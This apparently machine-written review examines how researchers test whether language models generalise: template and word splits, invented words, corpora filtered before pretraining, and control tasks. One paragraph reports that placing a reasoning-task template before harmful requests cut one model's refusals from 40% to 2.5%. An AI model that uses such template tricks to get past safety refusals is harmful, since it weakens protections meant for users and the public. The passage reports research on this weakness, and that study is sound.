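Rozen and colleagues suggest that BERT handles the number examples by recognising short sequences such as "more than 5", which look the same in long and short sentences. For a dative, it has to identify where each phrase begins and ends, which gets harder as the sentence grows. The explanation is plausible, but the complex templates have both more length and more depth, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. With only nine or ten templates at each end of the scale, a few unusual ones could also affect the result.

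The choice of template split should therefore depend on the feature being tested. If the feature can be identified from a few neighbouring words, test templates with more complicated syntax add little. If it depends on the structure of the whole sentence, as the main-verb feature in MSGS does, test templates as simple as the training templates may overstate how well the model generalises.

### Language models that rely on sentence patterns

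These precautions still matter because newer and larger models still rely on sentence patterns, as Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. Their templates are sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on about 21,600 statements of fact and gave each type of fact its own sequence. For instance, a city and its country might appear on either side of "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The wording is deliberately vague so that only the pattern, not the vocabulary, indicates geography.

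They then asked the models to complete facts, either in the pattern used for that type of fact or in one used for a different type. They also varied the wording. The table shows the share of correct completions for models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

| Wording | 1B, usual pattern | 1B, other pattern | 7B, usual pattern | 7B, other pattern | 13B, usual pattern | 13B, other pattern |
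|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 42% | 92% | 51% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 91% | 43% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 41% | 90% | 49% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 24% | 25% | 22% | 27% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% | 44% | 75% | 63% | 84% | 50% |

Switching to another pattern roughly halved accuracy, even though the facts and the general meaning stayed the same. Substituting antonyms made almost no difference when the sentence kept its usual pattern, so the models' answers depended little on what the sentence said about the two names. Substituting random words of the right parts of speech lowered accuracy a great deal. Shaib and colleagues open with an example of a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but such nonsense rarely produced the right answer in this experiment.

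The models had been trained on the "other" patterns, but with different types of fact, whereas the paraphrases had new structures. Larger models did much better on paraphrases of the usual pattern (84% for the largest, 53% for the smallest) but no better on a familiar pattern from another type of fact (40% and 42%). This suggests that, for larger models, a new template may be a weaker test of reliance on patterns than a familiar template associated with the wrong answer. The comparison is not clean, because the largest model reached only 50% on paraphrases of the other patterns, so the paraphrases probably kept some cue from the originals.

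Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained themselves, using prompts for judging whether a tweet is positive or negative. They compared two groups of templates, putting a template in the first group if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. With synonyms, OLMo-2 7B's accuracy was 85% on the first group and 48% on the second. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both. These gaps are weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment, partly because only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these prompts. The grouping is also a problem, because a clearer template would end up in the first group too, and its synonyms would probably also be clearer.

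Sentence patterns can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. OLMo-2 7B refused 40% of 1,000 such requests in their original form. When Shaib and colleagues put a template from a step-by-step reasoning task in front of each request, the model refused only 2.5%. A template from a mathematics task raised refusals to 48%.

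## Separating training words from test words

Testing on new templates doesn't stop a classifier from memorising words. It can learn that "slept" goes with 1 and "meow" with 0, because each verb has the same label in every template. MSGS therefore also has a word split, in which the words that determine the label differ between training and test.

The list wouldn't take long to learn. English has only about 200 irregular verbs, and about half of the 10,000 training sentences in an MSGS task have the label 1. Even if the program used every irregular verb, each would appear about 25 times on average. *Fast Breaking and Slow Building of textual inference models* (Shwartz, 2019) gives an idea of how few repetitions a network needs. It tested natural language inference on pairs of sentences that differed in one term, such as the contradictory pair "The man is holding a saxophone" and "The man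 is holding an electric guitar". ESIM, a network from 2017, was 40% accurate on word pairs that never occurred in its contradictory training examples, 71% on pairs that occurred one to four times, 91% on those that occurred five to nine times, and 98.5% on those that occurred 100 times or more. Frequent pairs such as "man" and "woman" may also be easier, so memorising might not explain the whole rise.

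### Learning random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a classifier can do purely by memorising words. They used probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal state while the network stays fixed. The network was ELMo, a 2018 language model, and the real task was to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in a collection of parsed English text.

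For comparison, they made up a task with no linguistic content. They drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, in roughly the same proportions as the real tags, and applied it to every occurrence of that word. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, it was an adverb in every sentence. (Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, but it is not the same as the control tasks in MSGS.)

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
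|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The linear probe only takes weighted sums of ELMo's internal values. Adding a layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random tags, so nearly all the extra capacity went into memorising. The three probes would have seemed equally good on the real tags alone.

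No probe can reach 100% accuracy on the random tags, because it can only memorise the tags of words seen in training and guess the rest. Its highest possible accuracy is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus some correct guesses. A word split reduces that share to zero for the words of interest.

Warstadt and colleagues cite this experiment when they write that classifiers can score perfectly on random labels, but the actual score was 92.8%. Still, memorising should be easier in MSGS because it has two labels instead of 45 and a much smaller vocabulary, and because fine-tuning can adjust all of RoBERTa, not just a small probe.

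How easily a classifier memorises words also depends on the network it reads, because the classifier first has to identify each word from that network's internal states. The linear probe's accuracy on random tags was 71.2% with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a substantial drop when the probe reads an untrained model, which contradicts Hewitt and Liang's assumption that a random-label score reflects the probe alone. The problem persists in newer models. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), Rizwan, Haider and colleagues trained linear probes to identify words from the internal states of models including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The probes did best in the early layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovered in later layers.

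### What MSGS divides

Warstadt and colleagues divide the words for three of the four linguistic features.

| Feature | What decides the label | Words divided? |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular past verb | Verbs such as "slept" and "meow" | Yes |
| Adjective | Adjectives such as "tall" | Yes |
| "Eager" or "likely" structure | Predicates such as "eager" and "likely" | Yes |
| Main verb in "-ing" | The ending and position of a verb | No |
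| Surface features involving "the" | "The", in one case with "a" | Not possible |

The sentences "Sue is eager to sleep" and "Sue is likely to sleep" differ only in the adjective. Linguists call "eager" a control predicate and "likely" a raising predicate.

The "-ing" verbs are shared between the domains. This is mostly harmless because many verbs can appear in either position. "Purring" is the main verb in "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not in "Cats who are purring eat mice", so a classifier that memorised one label for it would be wrong about half the time. Memorisation could help more in the sample paradigm. "Hate" can take a "that" clause and "destroy" can't, so in sentences of that type "hating" tends to be the main verb and "destroying" the embedded one. A classifier could learn part of the task by memorising which position each verb tends to take. This would help little in the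 test paradigm, where the main verb is "impress", but that is because of the template split, not the separation of words.

The two competing rules are not equally hard to apply in the test, because "the" is a single word and cannot be split between the training and test sets. A classifier that detects "the" can rely on the same word it saw in training, while one that detects irregular past-tense verbs has to recognise verbs that were not labelled during fine-tuning.

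This makes low scores harder to interpret. Suppose a classifier has memorised a list of the training verbs and also gives a little weight to "the". On familiar verbs, it relies on the list, and its answers seem to be based on grammar. On new verbs, the list is useless, so the classifier relies on "the" and its linguistic bias score falls towards −1. The inoculation sentences can reveal such a classifier, because they use the training verbs and the classifier can use its list to get them right. For the same reason, adding them to the training data may just strengthen the list.

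MSGS also gives every out-of-domain sentence for a divided feature both a new template and new deciding words. If a classifier fails on these sentences even in a control task, the score doesn't show which change caused the failure. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding sentences with new words in old templates and old words in new templates.

### Why "slept" is paired with "meow"

In the irregular-verb task, sentences labelled 1 contain a verb such as "slept". Sentences labelled 0 contain a regular verb in its present plural form, which is the same as its dictionary form, such as "meow" in "The cats meow".

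Warstadt and colleagues chose this form because most alternatives would reveal the class. In "The cat meows", the "-s" marks the verb as present, and in "The cats have meowed", the word "have" also identifies the class. A classifier could learn to output 0 whenever a sentence contains "-s" or "have", which would work on any new verb. The word split would not prevent this, since suffixes and auxiliaries are as hard to divide between training and test sets as "the".

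The drawback is that a model no longer needs the notion of an irregular verb to predict the labels. Every sentence with the label 1 is in the past tense and every sentence with the label 0 is in the present, so the rule "contains a past-tense verb" fits the whole dataset, including the test set. To separate this rule from the irregular-verb rule, the dataset would need sentences with regular past-tense verbs, such as "The cats meowed", with the label 0. A classifier could then use the "-ed" ending to reject those sentences, but it would still have to tell "slept" from "meow". Tense is a grammatical property, so a high score is still evidence against the surface rule, but it doesn't show that the model distinguishes irregular verbs from regular ones.

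### What a classifier needs to know about a new word

Suppose "slept" and "meow" appear in training, and "wrote" and "bark" in the test. The fine-tuning data doesn't indicate that "wrote" belongs with "slept", and the spelling doesn't help much, since the two words share only a "t" and an "e". If the classifier labels "wrote" correctly, pretraining must have already given the two words something in common.

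Success on a word split therefore shows that the model linked a label to a class of words it already knew, not that it learned the class from the task. That is enough for MSGS, but a child has to discover the class too. Experimenters who want to control that earlier knowledge need invented words or new embeddings (the numbers that represent a word inside the network).

The "-ing" feature is different because the ending is visible even on a new verb. A classifier could learn from fine-tuning that "-ing" matters and apply this to new verbs, provided it can find the main clause.

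A feature that Warstadt and colleagues dropped shows how demanding a word split can be. The task was to identify sentences containing a pair of antonyms, such as "The little girl likes the big dog". They divided 21 pairs of adjectives and 21 pairs of verbs between the domains. Learning that "little" and "big" are opposites doesn't help a classifier recognise a different pair, so it had to have learned the test pairs in pretraining. Even with no competing surface feature, only the publicly released RoBERTa, which had far more pretraining than the other models, could solve the task.

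Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the contrast between memorising and knowing, arguing that there is no difference in principle between a probe that learns a task and a representation that contains the relevant structure. They also estimated how much BERT's representations of words in context reveal about parts of speech, compared with the words alone. BERT's representations revealed more in only five of eleven languages, which suggests that a word's part of speech depends mostly on the word itself. Knowing which words are adjectives may then largely mean having a good list of them. Even if this is right, the word split is useful because it shows whether the list came from pretraining or from fine-tuning.

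### Changing the words but not the templates

Rozen and colleagues, whose syntactic splits varied sentence complexity, also tested BERT on new words in unchanged templates. They divided the six phrases for each slot into two groups and filled the same templates from each, producing two sets of sentences with the same syntax but different vocabulary. They then made another version of the second set with a different main verb, so that a model trained on "lend", for example, would be tested on a dative verb it had not seen.

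Rozen and colleagues trained BERT on up to 256 examples from each of five templates, or up to 1,280 in total. Its accuracy was similar whether the test used the training verb or a new one. The gap was smaller for simple sentences than for complex ones. They conclude that the training data doesn't need a wide variety of dative verbs.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the test was undemanding. Each template produced both valid and invalid inferences with the same verb, so a model could not have succeeded by memorising a label for "lend". Separating training words from test words tests for memorisation only if those words help predict the label.

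In Rozen and colleagues' other task, the correct label depends on the numbers. For example, "There are 31 apples on the table" implies "There are more than 25 apples on the table" because 31 is greater than 25. They trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on the same range, on 60 to 79 and on 200 to 299, again with unchanged templates. Accuracy on the two new ranges was still below 70% after 20,000 training examples and seemed to have levelled off, while accuracy on the training range was much higher. Accuracy on numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 was nearly the same as on 200 to 299.

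The range from 30 to 49 contains only 20 numbers, which make 400 ordered pairs. With 20,000 examples, BERT could have seen each pair about 50 times, so Rozen and colleagues' explanation that it mostly memorised pairs is plausible. On a random split with numbers from 2 to 999, BERT appeared to learn the task after about 10,000 examples. Without the split by range, Rozen and colleagues would have concluded that BERT only lacked practice with numbers.

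### Cues that survive a word split

Test words can resemble training words in ways unrelated to the intended feature, most simply in spelling. "Slept" and "kept" share an ending, so putting one in training and the other in the test leaves a usable cue. This cue may not be available to RoBERTa in common words, which it usually processes whole, but it divides rarer words into pieces that can appear in both sets. Adjective endings such as "-ful" and "-ous" raise the same problem. Experimenters can keep similarly spelled words on the same side of the split and add counterexamples to the other class, such as "they accept", which ends in "-ept" but is in the present tense. They can also match the two classes on the number of pieces per word.

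Differences in word frequency are harder to notice. Irregular verbs tend to be common, while a regular verb such as "meow" is rare, so a classifier could do fairly well by separating common words from rare ones. Dividing the verbs at random between training and test leaves this difference in both. Warstadt and colleagues don't mention matching the classes for frequency in their description of the data. This could be done by counting each form in the pretraining text and pairing verbs with similar counts, using common regular verbs such as "want" and "need" and rarer irregular pasts such as "strode". A stricter method would be to test on rare irregular verbs and common regular ones, so that a classifier relying on frequency would get the answers wrong.

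*Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) found that cues from meaning can account for most of a classifier's success. The classifiers had to decide whether one word implies another, as "cat" implies "animal". On one dataset of 14,547 word pairs, the best classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false positives. A classifier that received only the identity of the second word also scored 0.96, because it had in effect learned that the answer is usually yes when the second word is one like "animal".

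Levy and colleagues then divided the vocabulary so that no word appeared in both training and test, which meant discarding about half of each dataset. The best score on this dataset fell to 0.67, but classifiers that saw only the second word still reached 0.64. They had learned to recognise words that name categories, including words absent from training. Classifiers also accepted mismatched pairs such as "banana" and "animal" almost as often as true ones. Adding mismatched pairs to the training data as negative examples would balance this cue, because each category word would then appear in both classes.

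The MSGS feature that distinguishes "eager" from "likely" has a similar weakness. Many control predicates describe what someone wants or intends ("eager", "reluctant"), and many raising predicates describe how probable or apparent something is ("likely", "seem"). A classifier could therefore sort new predicates by topic without using sentence structure. Experimenters could weaken this cue by including control verbs such as "manage", which don't describe a wish, but they can't remove it completely. "Eager" is a control predicate because it attributes something to its subject, so part of the difference in meaning is the feature being tested.

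## What the model met in pretraining

A word split keeps the test words out of fine-tuning, but not out of pretraining. RoBERTa had processed a great deal of English before it was fine-tuned to separate "slept" from "meow", and that text almost certainly included "wrote" and "bark", along with every type of embedded clause in the MSGS templates.

Whether exposure in pretraining matters depends on the claim being tested. MSGS measures which of two features a model relies on when it could use either. Ordinary text contains no MSGS labels, so pretraining on text that includes "wrote" doesn't teach a model whether the word goes with 1 or 0. Only the fine-tuning sentences provide information about the labels, and they fit both rules. Exposure in pretraining is therefore harmless here, and the word split depends on it.

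Exposure during pretraining is a serious problem if the claim is that the model generalised to something it had never encountered. *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) illustrates this with Jean Berko's 1958 experiment on children. A child who hears "This is a wug" and calls two of them "wugs" must have some rule for plurals, since the child has never heard "wugs". If the experimenter had used "slug" instead, the child might simply have remembered "slugs".

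### COGS with invented words

To find out how much difference this makes, Kim and colleagues used *COGS*, a test that Kim and Linzen (2020) built for models without pretraining. The task is semantic parsing, or translating a sentence into a formula for its meaning. For "A cat smiled", the formula is cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that there is a cat and it is the one that smiled.

The 24,155 training examples have deliberate gaps. For example, "hedgehog" occurs in only one training sentence, as the subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and the test uses it as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). The test has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of gap. In 18 of these, a word appears in a role it never had in training. The other three require a new structure, such as clauses nested more deeply than any in training.

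Networks that Kim and Linzen trained from scratch averaged between 16% and 35%. T5-base, a model pretrained on a trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of web text, later reached about 83%. T5's pretraining text almost certainly contained "hedgehog" as a grammatical object, the use held out of the training set, so its higher score doesn't show that pretraining taught it to generalise.

Kim and colleagues restored the gap by replacing the controlled words (those that COGS restricts to certain roles) with strings such as "bahufowu". They searched T5's pretraining text to confirm that it did not contain the strings. They tried short and long strings, some with random letters and some with alternating consonants and vowels. Accuracy fell to between 64% and 69%, and the type of string made little difference.

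In a second experiment, each controlled word became a single new token with its own embedding, added to the model after pretraining. This guarantees, without any search, that the token never appeared in pretraining. Accuracy was 32% when the new embeddings started from random values, and about 6% when they started from the average of the existing embeddings or from spare ones that pretraining had never used. All these figures are averages over five runs, and in every case T5 had perfectly learned the training sentences with the controlled words.

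### How much of the drop is failed generalisation

T5 might lose accuracy because it can't move a new word into a new role, or because it has trouble with the new word in any role. To distinguish between these explanations, Kim and colleagues wrote another 12,000 test sentences in which the controlled words kept their training roles. For example, after training on "The bahufowu ate the cake", T5 had to translate "The bahufowu ate the donut".

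The table compares those sentences with the 18 kinds of gap that involve a new role for a word. It leaves out the three structural kinds, which T5 almost always gets wrong even with real words. Those failures may reflect the tasks as much as the model.

| Controlled words | Familiar role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 97% | 96% |
| Invented strings, four types | 70–78% | 74–80% |
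| New embeddings, random start | 79% | 37% |
| New embeddings, average start | 38% | 7% |
| New embeddings, unused spares | 40% | 7% |

With invented strings, T5 did no worse in new roles than in familiar ones, so the whole drop could come from trouble with unfamiliar strings. These figures give no sign that the new roles added difficulty, though they can't rule it out because the two sets contain different sentences. The original 83% overstated how well T5 handles words it has never seen. It's much less clear that the score overstated T5's ability to use a word in a new role, which is what the paper's title implies.

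With randomly initialised new embeddings, accuracy fell by 18 points in familiar roles and by about 60 in new ones. If trouble with the token and failure to extend it to a new role simply add up, the first accounts for a little under a third of the drop in new roles. With an average initialisation, about two thirds of the drop also appears in familiar roles, but a gap of 31 points remains between familiar and new roles. T5 was able to produce the new tokens, since about 97% of its formulas for new roles contained at least one, but the formulas were usually wrong.

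Pretraining seems to be part of the cause. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with T5-small, using randomly initialised embeddings, a version without pretraining scored 75% and the fully pretrained version scored 28%. One plausible explanation is that every embedding starts out random in a network without pretraining, so the new ones are at no disadvantage, whereas in a pretrained network they have to fit in with thousands that are already organised.

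Kim and colleagues also report that accuracy falls with more pretraining, but the evidence for a steady decline is weak. Accuracy was 52% after 50 million tokens, 79% after 100 million and 72% after a billion. It falls steeply only between a billion and a trillion tokens, where the source also changes from Wikipedia to web text.

The two controls suit different purposes. Invented strings resemble the made-up words that psychologists use with children, such as "gorp", and the unknown names and terms in real input. New embeddings have no obvious human counterpart, but they are useful for testing whether a model has a rule that works for any word. Such a rule should give the same result for "hedgehog", "bahufowu" and a new token, but T5 did not have one.

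### Other tests, new nouns and a new verb

The effect of invented strings also appears outside COGS. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, repeated the experiment and extended it to GeoQuery, a set of questions about geography written by people, and SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "turn left after jump twice". The scores of the pretrained models T5 and BART dropped sharply, but those of networks trained from scratch did not. This was expected, because those networks had not been exposed to either "hedgehog" or "bahufowu" before the experiment.

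Comparisons between models with and without pretraining were therefore uneven on the original tests. On COGS, T5 scored 83% and BART 79%, against 56% for the best network without pretraining. Replacing the words with invented strings also changed how the models ranked. The rank correlation between the original and altered tests was about 0.6 for COGS and below 0.3 for SCAN, while repeated runs on the same test had an average correlation of 0.76.

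New embeddings can also produce good results. In *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023) added two invented nouns to BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller relative of BERT. "Thax" was something people spray or load, and "gorx" was where they put it. They trained each model on just 12 sentences, such as "I sprayed the thax onto the door", and updated only the embeddings of the two nouns.

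The models then had to choose between the two nouns in 78 structures, including "It was the thax that the gorx was sprayed with", and mostly chose correctly. The embedding of "thax" had moved close to those of nouns for substances, and that of "gorx" close to those of nouns for countable objects. The models could then treat "thax" much like "paint", whose use with "spray" they had learned in pretraining. The task was also easier than COGS, because a random choice between two nouns is right half the time, while COGS requires a formula that is correct in every part.

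A second experiment introduced an invented verb with its own preferences for subject and object nouns. English speakers know that a noun that can be the object of an active verb can also be the subject of its passive, even if they have never heard that verb in the passive. Wilson and colleagues found that the models applied the new preferences correctly in yes/no questions, where the nouns and the verb keep their order, but poorly in passives, where the order is reversed. The pretraining data had contained many passives, but none with this verb.

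This matters for MSGS, which also tests RoBERTa, because a model can handle a structure well with verbs it knows and still lack a rule that covers new ones. MSGS's conclusion about preference still holds, but a high score on it doesn't show that the model has such a rule.

### Removing a construction before pretraining

Invented words let researchers control for the words in a model's pretraining data, but not for the sentence structures. To control for a structure, researchers have to remove it from the training text, pretrain their own model on what remains, and then test the model on that structure. This is expensive, so they generally use small models and limited text.

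Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They trained 12-layer models on the intact 100-million-word BabyLM corpus and on a version without the 2,448 sentences in which their search had found the construction (about 0.02% of the total). They repeated other sentences in the second version to keep the amount of text the same.

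The test had 2,027 items that people had rated as clearly acceptable. To pass an item, a model had to score the correct phrase higher than four damaged versions, one with the adjective and number swapped and three with a word missing. Models trained on the intact corpus passed about 70% of the items, and models trained on the filtered corpus passed 47%.

Misra and Mahowald give the chance level as 6.25%, the probability of winning four coin tosses in a row. That figure is too low, because the four comparisons all involve the same correct phrase and so aren't independent. A model that gave the five phrases random scores would put the correct one first 20% of the time. The result of 47% is still well above this.

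In 2024, Patil and colleagues applied the method to 15 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up and reuses it. The models have about 67 million parameters, and the full training text is 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. One filter removes every sentence in which a reflexive such as "themselves" follows a subject containing a relative clause. The test then includes pairs like "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence with "herself".

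Removing all the direct examples of a phenomenon generally had modest effects. Models trained on the full text scored 93.5% on pairs such as "this sketch" and "this sketches", so a large drop was possible. But for a few phenomena, including this one, the filter removed the construction only where it contained words from BLiMP's list. "Those products" stayed in the text because "products" is not on the list. In these cases, the experiment tests whether a model can extend a construction to new words, as a word split does, not whether it can do well without having seen the construction.

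The most recent of these experiments uses text closer to what a child hears. Yang and colleagues combined recorded speech, subtitles and simple written English into corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words for PoSH-Bench, a benchmark named after the poverty of the stimulus hypothesis. They removed questions with a relative clause on the subject (0.22% of sentences) and sentences with at least two nouns or pronouns before a reflexive (0.067%). The models had 29.6 million parameters for the smallest corpus and 110.6 million for the others.

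The table shows how often the models preferred the grammatical sentence in a pair, averaged over three runs. Guessing gives 50%. The unfiltered corpora contain the relevant sentences at their natural rate.

| Words of text | Questions, filtered | Questions, unfiltered | Reflexives, filtered | Reflexives, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 55.7% | 55.0% | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| 30 million | 54.7% | 53.3% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
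| 50 million | 53.8% | 54.1% | 65.1% | 62.1% |

Removing the direct evidence made almost no difference. Yang and colleagues take the scores on the filtered text as a sign that these models can learn hierarchical patterns from indirect evidence alone. This reading is generous for questions, where the scores are reliably but only slightly above 50%, and the models did no better with the direct evidence included. Since they barely learned the construction even then, the experiment can't show that they can learn it from indirect evidence alone.

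The results for reflexives are better, but uneven. After training on 50 million filtered words, the models scored 80% on sentences where the reflexive has to match a noun in its own clause ("The boy said the girl likes herself"). They scored 50% on sentences where they also had to choose between "the girl" and "the girl's dad".

PoSH-Bench also covers two phenomena that the filters did not target, which give a rough idea of the noise. One is the limit on shortening "want to" to "wanna", which rules out "Who do you wanna laugh?" With 10 million words, the models scored 78% on this with filtering and 65% without. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing other questions made the remaining "wanna" questions more prominent. Ordinary variation between runs seems at least as likely, since the filters removed so few sentences and the unfiltered runs had a standard deviation of 11 points. Either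 way, a difference of two or three points between filtered and unfiltered text means little on this benchmark.

### What a filter leaves behind

A filter can miss some of its targets, and a model might be able to learn from a few direct examples. Misra and Mahowald refined their search until it found 17 of 18 hand-marked examples; the one it missed was probably a typing error. To test the effect of missed examples, they took an otherwise intact corpus and changed 300 of the 2,448 phrases to a scrambled order that English doesn't allow, such as "a five beautiful days". If 300 stray examples could teach a construction, the models should have become better at the scrambled order and worse at the real one, but their scores barely changed.

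Yang and colleagues designed their filters to remove too much rather than too little, and checked the results by hand. In a sample of 1,000 remaining sentences with reflexives, they found six that the filters should have removed, which suggests about 30 in the whole corpus of 1.5 million sentences. They found none in a sample of 1,000 of the 11,000 remaining candidates for questions. The full set could still contain about 30, which would also be very few.

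Even a perfect filter leaves indirect evidence in the pretraining data. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* counts examples of a phenomenon as direct evidence and examples of related phenomena as indirect. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) distinguishes the two by whether the learner has to infer what is grammatical, as it must with indirect evidence. A model that succeeds after filtering has therefore generalised beyond the examples it met, though it still had indirect evidence to learn from.

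Misra and Mahowald looked for the indirect evidence by also removing related constructions from the training text. Models trained without phrases like "a few days", or without sentences like "Five miles is a long way to go", in which a plural measure takes a singular verb, gave lower scores to "a beautiful five days". Removing a much larger random portion of the text had a smaller effect, which supports the idea that the models had learned from the related constructions.

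One of the largest effects had a more superficial source. In the corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, and when Misra and Mahowald evened out the two frequencies, scores for the construction also fell. Some of the models' success must therefore come from "beautiful" being more likely than "five" after "a". This can't explain all of it, because simple models that predict each word from the previous one or three words passed none of the test items.

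This approach requires a guess about which sentences might help. Dai and colleagues avoid the guess by estimating the effect of every training sentence on a model's preferences in the BLiMP pairs. Suppose that $f$ measures how badly the model does on the pairs. Removing sentence $i$ from a training set of $N$ sentences changes $f$ by approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\, q^{T} H^{-1} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the model's prediction error on sentence $i$, the direction of parameter change that would raise that error fastest. The vector $q$ is the gradient of $f$, and $H$ describes how the total training error curves around the model's current parameters. When the result is large and positive, learning from the sentence also improved the model's answers on the pairs. Dai and colleagues use an approximation of this formula, adjusted so that sentences with large gradients don't dominate.

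For each phenomenon, they set aside the direct examples, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the text) and retrained the model. Accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 phenomena and all five starting models. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. The influential sentences often resemble the construction without being examples of it. For reflexives after a subject with a relative clause, one was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive but no relative clause.

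The experiment is good evidence that the remaining text matters, but Dai and colleagues chose the sentences using some BLiMP pairs and measured the damage on other pairs from the same templates. Part of the drop may therefore reflect these sentence patterns and not the grammar behind them, a problem that a template split would address. They acknowledge this for phenomena that the models had learned poorly, which also showed the largest drops. They did not check the 60,000 sentences by hand for direct examples that the filters had missed, so some of the "indirect" evidence may be direct.

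### Published tests in later training data

Once a test set is public, it can end up in pretraining data. Misra and Mahowald took their test phrases from an earlier published dataset, found that four of them occurred in the BabyLM corpus, and discarded those four. The overlap was probably coincidental, because the corpus is mostly speech, subtitles and books. Training data from the open web could contain whole test files.

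MSGS has been public since 2020. Its sentences alone would do little harm in pretraining, for the same reason that the word "wrote" does little harm there. The labels are more of a concern, because a file that lists disambiguating sentences with their linguistic labels is evidence for the linguistic rule. A model pretrained on such a file would in effect have received inoculation before the experiment began. The effect might be small, since fine-tuning has to connect the labels to the model's outputs anew, but it would push scores in the direction researchers hope to see.

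Invented words also lose their usefulness once they are published. "Bahufowu" was absent from T5's pretraining text, but a paper that later models may have trained on now includes example sentences that use it in the withheld role. Researchers can easily generate new strings for each model, and a program like the one that generated MSGS can fill new templates with new words. New embeddings can't leak because they don't exist until someone adds them.

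Checking for leaks requires access to the training text, which outsiders rarely have for the strongest models. GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on all nine parts of PoSH-Bench, and at least 96.8% on the questions that the small models could barely tell apart. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check the quality of the test sentences, and its training text doesn't matter for that purpose. But these scores are not evidence that GPT-5.4 could have learned the constructions without examples, because nobody outside OpenAI can search its training text for examples, remove them and retrain the model.

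## Telling a wrong rule from a missing ability

A classifier that scores −0.2 on an MSGS test may be using the surface rule part of the time. It may also be unable to recognise the linguistic feature, or able to recognise it only in familiar templates, or its training data may have contained too little evidence for the linguistic rule. The test score alone can't distinguish these causes, so MSGS also uses control tasks to check for the feature, auxiliary sentences to check the templates, and inoculation to check for missing evidence.

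### Control tasks and the 0.7 cut-off

MSGS has nine control tasks, one for each feature, and scores models on out-of-domain sentences. If a model can't learn to spot adjectives even with no competing feature, its use of title case in an ambiguous task doesn't show a preference, because title case was the only rule it could use.

Warstadt and colleagues ran each control on 13 RoBERTa models, 12 of which they had pretrained themselves on between a million and a billion words. They ran it once per model at each of three learning rates (settings for how much each training step changes the network). If a control run scored below 0.7, they dropped all results for that model and learning rate on tasks that involved the feature. One failed control for adjectives therefore removed 20 other runs, because adjectives were paired with five surface features and each pair had four levels of inoculation,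 including no inoculation.

A score of 0.7 corresponds to 85% accuracy when the errors are evenly split between the classes. A classifier can therefore pass while getting 15% of the control sentences wrong, and we shouldn't expect such a classifier to reach 1 on an ambiguous task. The paper gives no reason for choosing 0.7, but most control scores were close to 1, so a slightly different cut-off would probably make little difference.

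The surface features also need controls. A model that couldn't detect sentence length could use only the linguistic rule, and its high score would look like a preference for grammar.

Models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on the control tasks for adjectives and for the "eager" or "likely" structure. Both tasks use new words in the test, but that can't fully explain the poor results, because the same models could learn the irregular-verb task, which also uses new words in the test.

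These two features account for ten of the twenty ambiguous tasks. After the exclusions, the overall results for the smallest models come largely from irregular verbs and main verbs in "-ing", while those for the larger models cover all four features. Comparing the overall results therefore partly means comparing different tasks. Comparing models on one task at a time is safer, and Warstadt and colleagues also present the results this way, with the excluded runs in grey.

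Passing a control shows that a model can learn to use a feature from thousands of clear examples. It doesn't show that the model had the feature before fine-tuning, especially when the feature is "-ing", which is visible on any verb. It also doesn't show that the two competing features are equally easy to learn. A model might need far fewer examples to detect "the" than to find the main verb, and this difference could produce the surface preference.

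### What the auxiliary sentences add

Passing the control doesn't fully show that a classifier can handle the test templates, because the sentences for a linguistic feature sometimes change depending on which surface feature it is paired with. For example, the length tasks add subordinate clauses that the control doesn't need. The auxiliary sentences help check whether the classifier can handle the templates, because it will get them right if it can apply either rule there.

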